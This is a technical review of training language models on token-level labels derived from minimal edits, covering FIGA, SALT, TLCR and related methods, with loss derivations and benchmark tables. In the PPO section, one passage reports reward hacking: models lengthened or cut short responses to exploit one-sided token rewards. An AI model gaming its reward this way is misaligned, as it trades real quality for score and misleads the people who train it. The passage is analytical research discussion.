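The filter rightly keeps the penalty on "Sydney" and drops it on "coastal", which was true of Sydney. But it also keeps the penalty on "a", which is not an error. The harm is limited because the push on "a" is a third of the push on "Sydney". The filter measures confidence, and a model is usually most confident about articles, punctuation and the ends of words, so these keep their penalty whenever the alignment labels them negative. A factual error can also escape the penalty. If the model had given "Sydney" 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4, FIGA would not have penalised "Sydney".

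Guo and colleagues don't specify whether they recompute these probabilities during training. If they do, the penalty on "Sydney" stops once its probability drops below 0.55, so the filter also gives the penalty the floor it otherwise lacks. If the probabilities are fixed before training, the filter only selects tokens, and the penalty on the selected tokens remains unbounded.

In either case, most of the correction at this position comes from the first sum. "Sydney" and "Canberra" follow the same five words, so raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. With a weight of 1 on "Canberra", the update pushes the logit of "Sydney" down by 0.7, more than four times the push from the penalty. This only works for the first changed token, because "a" and "coastal" follow "Sydney", a context that never occurs in the revision.

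### FIGA's results on a 7B model

Guo and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with FIGA and with several established methods, and averaged each model's scores on seven measures. These were the reward score on 3,608 held-out prompts (multiplied by ten), the general-knowledge test MMLU, TruthfulQA, two tests of social bias, and ChatGPT's marks out of ten on two sets of open-ended prompts. The last column of the table is the same average, recalculated from their scores without TruthfulQA.

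| Method | Average of seven | TruthfulQA | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no further training | 31.7 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.1 | 22.0 | 32.6 |
| DPO | 32.7 | 34.8 | 32.3 |
| PPO, 85,000 items | 33.1 | 36.7 | 32.6 |
| FIGA | 34.9 | 42.0 | 33.7 |

PPO had almost five times as many items as FIGA. On FIGA's own data it averaged 31.5.

The average is a poor summary because it combines scores on different scales. One point out of ten in ChatGPT's ratings counts the same as one percentage point on MMLU. TruthfulQA scores vary far more than any others, from 22.0 to 42.0, so they largely determine the ranking. They account for about three quarters of FIGA's lead over supervised fine-tuning and a little under half of its lead over DPO and PPO. Without TruthfulQA, FIGA is still first, by 1.1 to 1.4 points, but supervised fine-tuning is no longer behind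 the untrained model.

A small human evaluation gives yet another order. Three people compared responses to 30 prompts and preferred FIGA to supervised fine-tuning on 57% of them, to DPO on 73% and to PPO with 85,000 items on 83%. Supervised fine-tuning, which has the lowest average in the table, thus came closest to FIGA here. With 30 prompts, 57% means 17 wins, which is hardly distinguishable from a tie. (Against ChatGPT, FIGA won 40%.)

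These results all come from 2023 experiments on one 7B model, with one figure per method and no measure of variation between runs. They make it plausible that edit-based weights helped a model of that size and quality, but they don't show how much a current model would gain.

### What each part of FIGA contributes

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. The last column again leaves out TruthfulQA.

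| Variant | Average of seven | TruthfulQA | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FIGA | 34.9 | 42.0 | 33.7 |
| No penalty (β = 0) | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.7 |
| Penalty on all negative tokens, no filter | 28.1 | 24.0 | 28.8 |
| Inverted filter: penalty only on low-probability tokens | 29.3 | 27.2 | 29.7 |
| No penalty, positive tokens chosen by bag of words | 32.7 | 29.3 | 33.3 |
| No penalty, tokens scored by ChatGPT | 31.4 | 21.7 | 33.0 |
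| Reference answers in place of revisions | 31.1 | 26.7 | 31.8 |
| No selection of prompts by reward | 32.1 | 28.8 | 32.6 |

Removing the filter does the most damage. The trained model scores lower on TruthfulQA than it did before training, its MMLU score falls from 39.2 to 28.1 (guessing gives 25), and its reward score falls from 3.96 to 3.01. Inverting the filter is nearly as harmful, so penalties on low-probability tokens seem to cause most of the damage, as the size of the updates they produce would suggest.

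The penalty itself raises the average by only 0.7, all of it from a five-point gain on TruthfulQA. Across the other six measures, the model does just as well without it. The penalty could plausibly help on TruthfulQA because that benchmark tests popular misconceptions and the filtered penalty targets confident false statements. But the TruthfulQA score varies so much between variants that chance could also produce a five-point difference. With β at 0.2, the average was 34.2, the same as with no penalty.

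Guo and colleagues tested the other ways of choosing positive tokens without a penalty, so the score to compare them with is the 34.2 that the bag-of-words rule averaged without one. In one test, they asked ChatGPT to rate from 0 to 5 how much each word improved the answer. They rescaled the ratings to weights between 0.7 and 1.3 and gave words ChatGPT did not mention a weight of 0.3. This averaged 31.4, and a simpler version, with a weight of 1 for every word ChatGPT rated above 0, averaged 31.6. So in 2023, comparing two texts mechanically worked better than asking a language model which words mattered, though a current model might well do better.

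Training on reference answers instead of minimal revisions lowered the average score by 3.8 points, to 31.1, with lower scores on every measure. Only the filter on the penalty made a larger difference. When the target text is mostly new, the alignment labels most of it positive, and the weighted loss becomes close to ordinary fine-tuning, which also averaged 31.1. FIGA did better with more data, averaging 31.8 with 4,000 items, hardly above Alpaca-7B itself, and 33.4 with 8,000.

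### SALT and unlikelihood training

Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) also trained on both versions of an edited text in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, but they used edits that people had made at work. Their company, Abridge AI, drafts medical notes from recordings of doctors' appointments, and doctors and scribes correct the drafts before filing them. In one example, the model wrote "chest pain" when the patient had denied having any, and the corrected note reads "Denies chest pain."

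The method, SALT, aligns the model's summary with the edited one using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which is similar to Levenshtein alignment. If an editor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", the alignment matches "patient" and "aspirin". SALT labels the removed words "takes", "one" and "daily" negative, and the added words "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" positive.

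For the negative tokens SALT uses unlikelihood training, a technique that Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019. Instead of minimising $\log p$, the model minimises $-\log(1-p)$, which amounts to maximising the probability of writing anything else. As Yao and colleagues describe their aims, the loss for a pair of summaries with all weights at 1 is

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{\text{negative}}\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)-\sum_{\text{all others}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

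where "all others" includes the words that the editor kept, a difference from FIGA.

The printed formulas do not match these aims. One applies the unlikelihood term to the words that the editor added, which would teach the model to avoid the corrections. The appendix gives the removed words a weight of −1, but a negative weight on an unlikelihood term would make those words more probable. A weight of −1 would make sense on an ordinary log-likelihood loss, where it would produce the same kind of penalty as FIGA's, at twice the strength. The trained models repeat fewer of the removed words, so the code presumably does what the researchers intended, but the paper doesn't make clear which penalty the code uses.

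The model can't lower the unlikelihood loss below zero. The loss's gradient on a penalised token's logit has size $p$, the token's probability, so it shrinks as the token becomes rare. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives a general version of this result: when the penalised tokens have a total probability of $m$, the sizes of the gradients on all the logits sum to $2m$. Half of that total lowers the logits of the penalised tokens, and the other half raises those of the alternatives.

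| Negative token | Probability | Push from FIGA's penalty, before the filter | Push from unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| a | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| coastal | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

Unlikelihood therefore doesn't need FIGA's filter to prevent runaway penalties on rare tokens. But it pushes hardest on the tokens the model is surest of, and in the example the largest push falls on the harmless "a". *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a serious defect, because the loss goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1 and many of the tokens in that range are punctuation and other routine parts of language. The paper describes the result as exploding gradients. The push on the logit never exceeds 1, however, so the danger comes more from many strong pushes on harmless tokens than from a single unlimited one. SALT limits this danger by applying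 the penalty only where the alignment found a change.

### What SALT achieved

Yao and colleagues first trained T5-small, a small summarisation model, on 52,000 doctor–patient conversations, then trained it further on 1,279 summaries that users had edited. The edits changed about 6% of the tokens. The table gives the overlap in words (ROUGE-1) and in medical terms between the model's new summaries and the reference, which for the new data is the user's edited version. "Replay" means mixing in some of the older training data.

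| Training | New data, words | New data, medical terms | Older data, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the older data | – | – | 36.07 |
| Likelihood on edited summaries only | 57.77 | 61.02 | 34.27 |
| SALT, both summaries | 58.39 | 62.13 | 34.79 |
| Likelihood, with ordinary replay | 59.57 | 62.52 | 35.55 |
| SALT, with SALT on the replayed data | 60.43 | 63.44 | 36.26 |

Using both summaries helped slightly on every measure. The 0.62 gain in word overlap is about the size of the uncertainty, and the 95% intervals of the two results (57.77 ± 0.28 and 58.39 ± 0.57) overlap. Replay contributed more than the penalty. Without replay, the model forgot some of what it had learned from the older data.

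Another measure counts how many of the words that users removed or added appear in the new summaries. Compared with likelihood training, SALT repeated 5% fewer of the removed words, but it also produced 7% fewer of the added ones. Training on the model's own summaries without the edited versions led to larger drops, of 17% for removed words and 18% for added words. A penalty teaches a model what to avoid, and there is no reason it should also teach the model to produce the right replacement. SALT did better on medical terms, producing 7% more of those that users had added.

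The SALT researchers also tried raising and lowering the weight on the changed words in likelihood training. Word overlap was 57.84 with a higher weight and 57.70 with a lower one, so the weight made practically no difference. FIGA puts all of its positive weight on the changed words. SALT's results do not contradict that choice, but they give little reason to expect much improvement from adjusting the weight alone.

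A larger model, T5-large, scored lower in word overlap with the penalty and no replay (63.47) than with likelihood alone (64.28). This may be because the edits had corrected T5-small's summaries, so T5-large was learning to avoid another model's mistakes, but one comparison can't establish that.

Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with DPO, using GPT-2 (117 million parameters). SALT reached a word overlap of 0.394, compared with 0.379 for the better of two DPO settings. They attribute this to DPO treating the model's whole summary as rejected text, even though most of its words also appear in the edited version. They suggested restricting DPO to the negative tokens.

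### Simulated edits

Edited notes are scarce, but most summarisation datasets contain a reference summary for each item. Yao and colleagues therefore had their model summarise conversations that already had reference summaries, and treated each reference as if someone had produced it by editing the model's summary. They call these pairs imitation edits.

The references were written independently, so the alignment marked 45.59% of the tokens as changed, compared with 6.17% for real edits. To reduce this share, the researchers penalised a negative token only if it stood next to another one, reasoning that isolated negative tokens are often punctuation or plural endings. They also discarded any pair in which more than 60% of the model's summary had changed. These two rules lowered the share of changed tokens to 19.07% and removed 21.38% of the data.

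The rule about neighbouring tokens would fail on the Sydney answer. It would not penalize "Sydney", which stands alone between two kept tokens, but it would penalize "a coastal", which is a run of two. The rule works for errors that span several tokens but misses single-token errors such as a wrong name or number, which are often the most important errors in a factual answer.

Simulated edits nevertheless improved the summaries somewhat. On news articles the model had not seen, word overlap was 36.44 before training, 36.97 after likelihood training on the references and 37.59 after SALT. On medical conversations it had already trained on, more likelihood training lowered the score from 36.07 to 35.77, SALT raised it slightly to 36.16, and training only on the model's own summaries raised it most, to 37.39. The researchers think the model had begun to overfit the references. If so, only the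 penalty on its own mistakes still gave it new information.

### What later work kept and dropped

Minimal revision of a model's own text is the idea that has lasted best. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock et al., 2026) applies it to problems that a model fails in all 16 attempts. A stronger model makes the smallest edit that turns a failed attempt into a correct one, an automatic checker confirms the answer, and the two texts are compared to find the changed tokens. The loss on each pair of texts covers only those tokens, as in FIGA.

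Their experiments test the value of small edits more cleanly than FIGA's did, because they compared only correct revisions, while FIGA's revisions and reference answers differed in quality as well as in closeness to the original. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on school mathematics problems with three sizes of edit. On hard problems, the two larger rewrites gave 54% and 45% of the accuracy that minimal edits gave. Accuracy on other problems of the same kind was 0.916 after training on minimal edits and 0.807 after the largest rewrites. Training on the dataset's own solutions gave 87% of the minimal edits' accuracy on the hard problems, but accuracy on the other problems was only 0.744. Minimal revision seems to help mainly by preserving what the model could already do.

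FIGA and SALT collect the model's mistakes once, before training, so they keep penalising text that the model may no longer write as it changes. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh and colleagues) instead collects new attempts and corrections in every round. Averaged over several tasks, accuracy on hard problems reached 0.37 with fresh corrections but levelled off near 0.20 with a fixed set. Training on the fixed set also made the model forget. Its score on other problems rose briefly, then fell well below the starting level, while with fresh corrections it stayed steady.

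They also replaced the unbounded penalty with a DPO-style contrast between the added and removed tokens, much as Yao and colleagues had suggested. This loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the added tokens become more likely relative to the removed ones. The full method combines the contrast with ordinary training on answers that the model got right by itself. Alone, the contrast reached only 73% of the full method's accuracy on hard problems, compared with 81% for ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected answers, although the fine-tuning results varied much more between runs.

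*Edit, Don't Imitate* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal of a minimal edit but never generates the revision. A teacher model, instructed to correct a wrong answer with as few changes as possible, scores the tokens already there. Training then lowers the probability of only those tokens to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does, which are about 2% of the tokens in wrong answers. The penalty on a token stops once the student's probability falls to the teacher's, so each token has its own threshold, whereas FIGA uses 0.55 for all of them.

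Later work also uses unlikelihood training, but in these examples something other than an edit determines which tokens are penalised. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* penalises a next token only if it breaks a set of formal rules and is among the parser's 32 most probable. Pei and colleagues prompt a model to reason carelessly and penalise each token in proportion to how much this prompt raises its probability. A word like "a" is about equally likely with or without the prompt, so it would receive little penalty. They also replace $-\log(1-p)$ with $1/(2-p)$, which stays between 0.5 and 1. On the Sydney tokens, this version pushes "Sydney" down by 0.12 and the other two by 0.07 each, before the weighting by the prompt's effect. It is the only penalty discussed here that falls hardest on the actual error without a filter. Models of three sizes, trained without corrected answers,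 gained an average of 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points over seven mathematics benchmarks.

Some work on edits does not use token labels. The data in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (2025) include passages of creative writing before and after editing, with a quality score for each version. One passage's score rises from 3.3 to 7.0 after editing. A model trained on such scores can learn that the edited passage is better, but the scores do not show which of the many changes improved it.

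## How can a reward model learn from edits to score new text?

FIGA's weight of −0.5 on "Sydney" applies only to that token in one original response. If the model later writes "Australia's capital city is Sydney ." or tells another user that the capital of Brazil is Rio de Janeiro, there is no revision to align the new text with, and so no label to turn into a reward.

A reviser could correct each new response as the model produces it, which is roughly what Deshmukh and colleagues do once per round. PPO would then have to wait for the reviser at every step, and each label would still depend on a single revision. The alternative is to collect edit labels once and train a model to predict the label that a token would have received. (RLMEC instead scores tokens with a model that learned to write corrections.)

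Prediction also averages out some of the noise in the labels. If half of all revisers would delete a certain word, any one revision labels it either negative or neutral, but a model trained on many revisions can learn that the two labels are equally likely. Prediction can't remove an error that every revision shares, such as the negative label on "a" in the Sydney answer, and training on more data only makes the model predict that label with more confidence.

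### From preference pairs to edit labels

*TLCR*, by Yoon and colleagues, starts from a public collection of 112,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The paper uses 20% of them for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning.

The chosen and rejected responses are separate answers that differ almost everywhere, so aligning them would reveal little. GPT-4 therefore receives the prompt and both responses, works out why the chosen one is better, and revises the rejected one as little as possible. The researchers include the chosen response because "good" is hard to define in an instruction, and an example makes it more concrete. Like FIGA's reviser, GPT-4 can also take missing facts from the chosen response.

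Levenshtein alignment then labels the tokens of both versions positive, negative or neutral by the same rule as in FIGA.

### The discriminator and its reward

The model that learns from these labels is called a discriminator. It starts as a copy of Llama-2-7B and outputs a number $D$ between 0 and 1 for each token, based on the prompt, the preceding tokens and the token itself. Its loss on a token is the binary cross-entropy

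$$\ell=-p\log D-(1-p)\log(1-D)$$

where the target $p$ is 1 for a positive token, 0 for a negative token and 0.5 for a neutral one. During reinforcement learning, each sampled token gets the reward

$$r=2D-1$$

which runs from −1 to 1.

The targets determine what this reward measures. Suppose that a given token in a given context is positive with probability $P_+$, negative with probability $P_-$ and neutral with probability $P_0$. The average loss is then

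$$-\big(P_++\tfrac12P_0\big)\log D-\big(P_-+\tfrac12P_0\big)\log(1-D)$$

The two coefficients add up to 1, and an expression of this form is smallest when $D$ equals the first of them. At the optimum, therefore, $D=P_++\tfrac12P_0$. Since the three probabilities also add up to 1,

$$r=2P_++P_0-1=P_+-P_-$$

A perfectly trained discriminator rewards a token with the probability that it is positive minus the probability that it is negative.

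| Positive | Negative | Neutral | $D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last two rows get the same reward, even though revisers almost never touch the token in one and always edit it in the other, adding it as often as they remove it. Thedisputed token might be an opening such as "Certainly", if GPT-4 inserts it into curt answers and deletes it from wordy ones. This makes little difference to PPO, which responds to the average. But a person who reads the rewards to find doubtful passages can't distinguish a safe token from a disputed one, whereas a discriminator with three outputs could separate the two cases.

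Because the reward model learns from edit labels, the size of a token's reward reflects how likely the token is to carry one label rather than another. Yoon and colleagues describe these continuous values as degrees of preference, but the training targets are just three kinds of label, with no degrees. If GPT-4 replaces a harmless word as reliably as it replaces a wrong capital, both end up with rewards near −1.

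GPT-4 was given the chosen response when it made the revision, but the discriminator has to score new text without one. To give "Sydney" a low reward in a new answer, it has to rely on what Llama-2-7B learned about Australia before this training. The printed examples suggest that this works at least some of the time. One response names Elon Musk as the chief executive of Mars, Inc., and the discriminator marks the name negative. In a response that keeps repeating a correct list of prime numbers, it marks the first list positive and the repeats negative. It also marks "samoosa" negative, which the researchers attribute to a spelling error, although "samoosa" is the usual spelling in South Africa.

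### How PPO uses the token rewards

The PPO stage works as described earlier, except that every token has its own reward in addition to the KL penalty. A token's advantage includes the rewards of later tokens, so PPO can partly correct for misleading labels on words that changed only because another word did.

Suppose the discriminator gives "Sydney" −0.8, "a" −0.3, "coastal" −0.4 and every other token 0. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1 and the KL penalty left out, the rewards from "a" onwards add up to −0.7. If the value model has learned that text after "Sydney ," usually collects −0.7, the advantage of "a" is zero, and PPO doesn't push its probability up or down. The rewards from "Sydney" onwards add up to −1.5, so the advantage of "Sydney" includes the penalties for all three tokens, minus the value predicted before it. FIGA, by contrast, applies the penalty for "a" to "a" itself. PPO's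 correction depends on an accurate value model, which it doesn't have early in training.

Adding up rewards over tokens also makes the total depend on the response's length. When Yoon and colleagues ran PPO without the negative rewards, responses grew longer, and when they left out the positive rewards instead, responses shrank. The researchers call this reward hacking, and it came with a steep rise in perplexity and in divergence from the starting model.

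The signs of the rewards explain both runs. If no token can lose points, adding a sentence can only raise the total. If no token can gain points, the best possible total is 0, and the surest way to get it is to stop immediately. Using both positive and negative rewards removes these two extremes, but a model can still have an incentive to write more. If it can keep writing tokens with an average reward of 0.05, it gains 5 points from every hundred extra tokens, unless the KL penalty outweighs them.

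### TLCR's benchmark results

The main comparison uses MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. All the models derive from Llama-2-7B, and each reported score is an average of three runs.

| Method | First turn | Second turn | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.78 | 3.01 | 3.90 |
| PPO, sequence-level reward from revised data | 4.90 | 3.53 | 4.21 |
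| DPO | 5.10 | 3.56 | 4.33 |
| FIGA, as rerun by Yoon and colleagues | 5.11 | 3.57 | 4.35 |
| PPO, sequence-level reward from original pairs | 5.29 | 4.08 | 4.68 |
| ReMax, sequence-level reward | 5.66 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| PPO, fixed token rewards | 5.47 | 4.30 | 4.89 |
| TLCR | 5.71 | 4.38 | 5.04 |

The variant with fixed token rewards uses the same discriminator but rounds its output to +1, −1 or 0. A token gets 0 when the discriminator's confidence in either direction is below 0.6, which means the unrounded reward is between −0.2 and 0.2. A token with an unrounded reward of −0.25 therefore gets the same −1 as a near-certain error. Rounding lowers the MT-Bench score by 0.15, which is a small difference for 80 questions, and the published scores include no measure of spread.

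TLCR's lead over ReMax, a simplified alternative to PPO, comes almost entirely from the second turn. Their first-turn scores differ by 0.05.

Yoon and colleagues list FIGA among the methods with fixed token-level rewards, but its numbers are loss weights on fixed texts. The gap in score between FIGA and the fixed-reward variant therefore reflects both the difference in the numbers and the difference between fixed and sampled text. FIGA scores almost the same as DPO, which also trains on fixed text. FIGA beat PPO in its own experiments but trails it by 0.33 here, so the ranking clearly depends on the data and the model.

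TLCR did better in other evaluations. On the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared pairs of responses and chose TLCR's over sequence-level PPO's in 77.19% of cases, FIGA's in 77.31%, ReMax's in 66.65% and the fixed-reward variant's in 60.76%. GPT-4 also wrote the revisions used to train the discriminator, so its choices may be biased towards its own style. A small human evaluation, in which five people picked the best of four responses to each of 100 prompts, provides some check on this. TLCR received 45.23% of the votes, where an even split would have given it 25%.

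TLCR also scored well on a reward it had never trained on. Its responses averaged 4.13 under the ordinary reward model, close to the 4.28 of the model trained to maximise that score. The fixed-reward variant averaged only 3.04.

### What a label accuracy of 81.4% is worth

On held-out data, the discriminator predicted the edit labels with 81.4% accuracy. Yoon and colleagues take this as confirmation that the discriminator reflects token-level human preferences. But the labels come from GPT-4's revisions, so the figure shows at most agreement with GPT-4. Even that agreement is hard to judge without knowing how often each label occurs.

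A minimal revision leaves most tokens neutral, so a program that always answers "neutral" can score well. In the edited medical notes of Yao and colleagues, where users changed about 6% of the tokens, it would be right 94% of the time. An accuracy of 81.4% over all three labels beats this program only if more than 18.6% of the tokens changed. That many could have changed here, because part of the data consists of harmful answers, and the smallest acceptable revision of a harmful answer may be a refusal that shares almost no words with the original.

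The 81.4% figure might also cover only positive and negative tokens, which would suit a discriminator with a single output. In that case, if the two labels were equally common, random guessing would score 50%, and 81.4% would be a good result. The paper doesn't report each label's share or the rule for scoring neutral tokens.

*TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), not to be confused with TLCR, reports both kinds of figure for a similar model and shows how much they can differ. Its reward model marks each token of an image description as right or wrong. The smaller version reaches a token accuracy of 98.6%, but more than 95% of the tokens in the data are right, so marking every token as right would already score above 95%.

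They also measured average precision on the wrong tokens. This metric ranks all tokens from most to least suspect and checks how many near the top are wrong. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about the percentage of tokens that are wrong, here under 5. The 98.6% model scores 41.3. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, had a token accuracy of 95.5% and an average precision of 19.7. When it had to decide whether a description contained any error, it was right 52.9% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Average precision would be more informative for TLCR's discriminator than its overall accuracy.

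### Averaging token rewards in a preference loss

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, also train a reward model on minimal revisions, but without edit labels. They worked in AlpacaFarm, a research environment that supplies instructions, preference pairs and an evaluation. They kept only the less preferred response from each pair and had Claude-2, an Anthropic model from 2023, revise it. This gave them the same number of pairs, each made up of a response and its revision.

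Claude-2 is prompted to make minimal changes that make the response more helpful, with a reminder to keep most of the text. It does not receive the preferred response, so unlike GPT-4 in TLCR, it has to supply any missing facts itself. In one example, the original response lists oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. Claude-2 replaces iron with aluminium and rewrites a later sentence about iron's uses.

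The reward model gives every token a reward $r_t$ and scores a response of $T$ tokens by their average:

$$R(y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

The loss is the one that InstructGPT's reward model uses, applied to these averages, with the revision as the preferred response. Both versions of the Sydney answer have eleven tokens, so if the kept tokens have equal rewards in both and cancel, the loss comes down to

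$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{r_{\text{Canberra}}+r_{\text{an}}+r_{\text{inland}}-r_{\text{Sydney}}-r_{\text{a}}-r_{\text{coastal}}}{11}\right)$$

Training raises the first three rewards and lowers the other three. The model can't learn the difference between "Sydney" and "a" from this pair alone. It needs many pairs, because "a" appears in both originals and revisions, while a wrong capital appears mostly in originals.

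Because the loss compares two averages, adding the same constant to every token's reward leaves it unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which reward counts as zero. The constant does matter in PPO, which uses the sum of the rewards still to come. If every reward is 0.1 too high, 50 extra tokens add 5 undeserved points, whatever they contain. If every reward is too low, the model is rewarded for stopping early. TLCR fixes the zero point by giving neutral tokens a target of 0.5, but Xu and colleagues describe no equivalent.

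They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on these rewards, and Claude judged whether each response was better than one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Reward | Data for the reward model | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | Claude-2 revisions | 51.6% ± 1.8 |
| Sequence-level | Claude-2 revisions | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| Sequence-level | Original preference pairs | 46.5% ± 1.8 |

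The revised data accounts for 4.7 points of the 5.1-point difference between the top and bottom rows. Token rewards add the other 0.4 points, far less than the uncertainty.

The reward models differ even more. The one trained on revisions scored the better response higher in 85.2% of cases, compared with 58.2% for the one trained on the original pairs. Xu and colleagues conclude that revisions teach a model to recognise good responses. They don't specify which pairs made up the evaluation set, though, so the gap may have a simpler explanation. If each model was tested on held-out pairs of its own kind, the model trained on revisions had the easier task, because Claude-2's revisions often do more than correct errors. Of the three revisions printed in full, one lengthens the response from 98 to 129 words and another from 89 to 138 (counted from the printed text), and each adds a closing sentence.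 A model that had only learned to prefer longer text would rank both pairs correctly.

PPO with token rewards reached its best performance in two hours, while ordinary PPO took four hours on the same hardware. The two setups differed in both the data and the form of the reward, so either difference could explain the time saved.

### Two controls that disagree

Both papers trained a sequence-level reward model on revised responses, to separate the effect of the data from that of token rewards. Their results suggest opposite conclusions.

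| | Sequence reward, original pairs | Sequence reward, revised pairs | Token rewards, revised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLCR (MT-Bench score) | 4.68 | 4.21 | 5.04 |
| Xu and colleagues (win rate) | 46.5% | 51.2% | 51.6% |

In TLCR, switching to revised data lowers the score by 0.47 points, and adding token rewards then raises it by 0.83. In Xu and colleagues' work, switching to revised data produces nearly all of the gain.

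The 46.5% in the second row is one reason to distrust the contrast. Xu and colleagues took it from the paper that introduced AlpacaFarm instead of running that baseline themselves, so it may come from a different judge or slightly different training. They used Claude to judge their own models, which had learned from revisions by Claude-2. Yoon and colleagues ran all of their baselines in one setup. If part of the 4.7 points comes from the borrowed baseline, the effect of the data is smaller than it looks.

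The last two columns show results that each team measured in its own way. The two reward models of Xu and colleagues learn from the same information, one comparison per pair, and the token-level model only spreads it over the tokens. TLCR's discriminator also learns which tokens GPT-4 changed. The results may differ because labels on each token help, while a token-level reward model trained without them gains little. This explanation fits both results, but neither team tested it.

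Revised data hurt performance in TLCR, possibly because a minimal revision differs from its original in only a few words. A sequence-level model trained on such pairs learns to separate near-identical texts. During PPO it has to score responses that differ in content, structure and length, but it has seen few such contrasts in training. Switching to revisions also discards the chosen responses, which people had preferred. Claude-2's looser revisions may have kept more of the broad contrasts. Replacing the original AlpacaFarm pairs also lost less information about preferences, if a reward model trained on them really ranks only 58.2% of pairs correctly.

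Crossing the two factors, with the same revisions, the same base model and a judge from another developer, would settle most of this.

### Later models trained on edits

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on a newer model. Two later studies come close, because both compare token labels with whole-response labels on the same data, but they get their edits by having a language model damage correct text rather than by correcting flawed text.

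Fu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B make correct image descriptions false by changing as little as possible, for instance by turning a dog into a cat or one duck into four. They used a second prompt to check that the result was not just a paraphrase. Revisions often replace words that were fine. This method avoids that problem because a change that makes a true sentence false marks a real error, though the articles around it may change along with the noun. However, a language model's own mistakes may look different from the ones another model invents.

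The comparison model had the same architecture, data and settings, but its loss was computed only at the last token of each response. Token labels helped a little in judging whether a whole description was correct, even though that task doesn't require them. The token-level model was right 83.1% of the time and the comparison model 81.1%. With a larger base model, the figures were 88.2% and 86.7%.

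Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, use the labels without any reinforcement learning. They train a language model to classify each token of a damaged summary as faithful or not, using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additions to them. They then discard the classifier's output layer, keep the additions, and let the model write summaries as usual. They tested the model on 11 summarisation datasets not used in its training, with an automatic fact-checker scoring each summary from 0 to 1.

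| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on each token | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Label on each summary | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.816 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 |

Token labels beat summary labels on all three models. The comparison is not quite even on Qwen and Gemma, because the method with summary labels trained every layer, while the method with token labels did not train the last layers, which Huang and colleagues had found to work better. They also ran a version of TLDR that uses token labels and trains every layer. It scored 0.853 on Qwen and 0.833 on Gemma, about 0.010 and 0.017 higher than summary labels, but the lead on Qwen is smaller than the variation between TLDR's own runs. On Llama, the methods with token and summary labels trained the same layers, and the gap of 0.048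 is the largest of the three.

Huang and colleagues propose that learning to spot errors makes a model write fewer of them because the additions to the weights have two parts. One detects whether the current text resembles an error, and the other shifts the model's internal state in response. After training on token labels, the first part separates good tokens from bad ones with a score of 0.75, compared with 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.5 for chance. The researchers do not claim that this separation causes the better summaries.

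They also varied the labels. The original data had 2.91 million labelled tokens, 67% of them good and 33% bad. Shifting the balance towards either kind made little difference on Qwen, but training on good tokens alone clearly lowered the score, even though this set was slightly larger than a balanced one that did well. TLCR had similar trouble with one-sided rewards, although this experiment has no reward or incentive about length. Random labels hurt Llama and Gemma, as expected, but Qwen still improved on its untrained version, so part of its gain may be unrelated to what the labels mark.

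Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on word labels for real machine translations. The labels came from *MLQE-PE*, the dataset whose correction-based tags mark about three times as many words as human annotators do. On new text in the same four language pairs, the resulting model scored 0.930 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.919 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.897 for unlikelihood training. The experiment has only one figure per method and no control with whole-sentence labels, but it suggests that such labels can help a current model translate text that nobody has corrected, even if many of them are wrong.

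### Token scores without edits

Token-level scores can also come from an ordinary reward model, which produces an output at every position, although training uses only the last one. Nikulkov (2026) tested the earlier outputs in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* by having reward models pick the better of two responses from only the first half of each. A standard model based on Qwen3-8B was right 52.0% of the time.

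He then added two terms to the loss. One pulls every intermediate output towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the output at the next token. Accuracy on half-responses rose to 74.3%, and to 88.9% with Qwen3-32B, while accuracy on full responses hardly changed. The difference between two successive outputs then serves as the score for one token. When a list of Fibonacci numbers contained 10 in place of 8, the output dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered afterwards.

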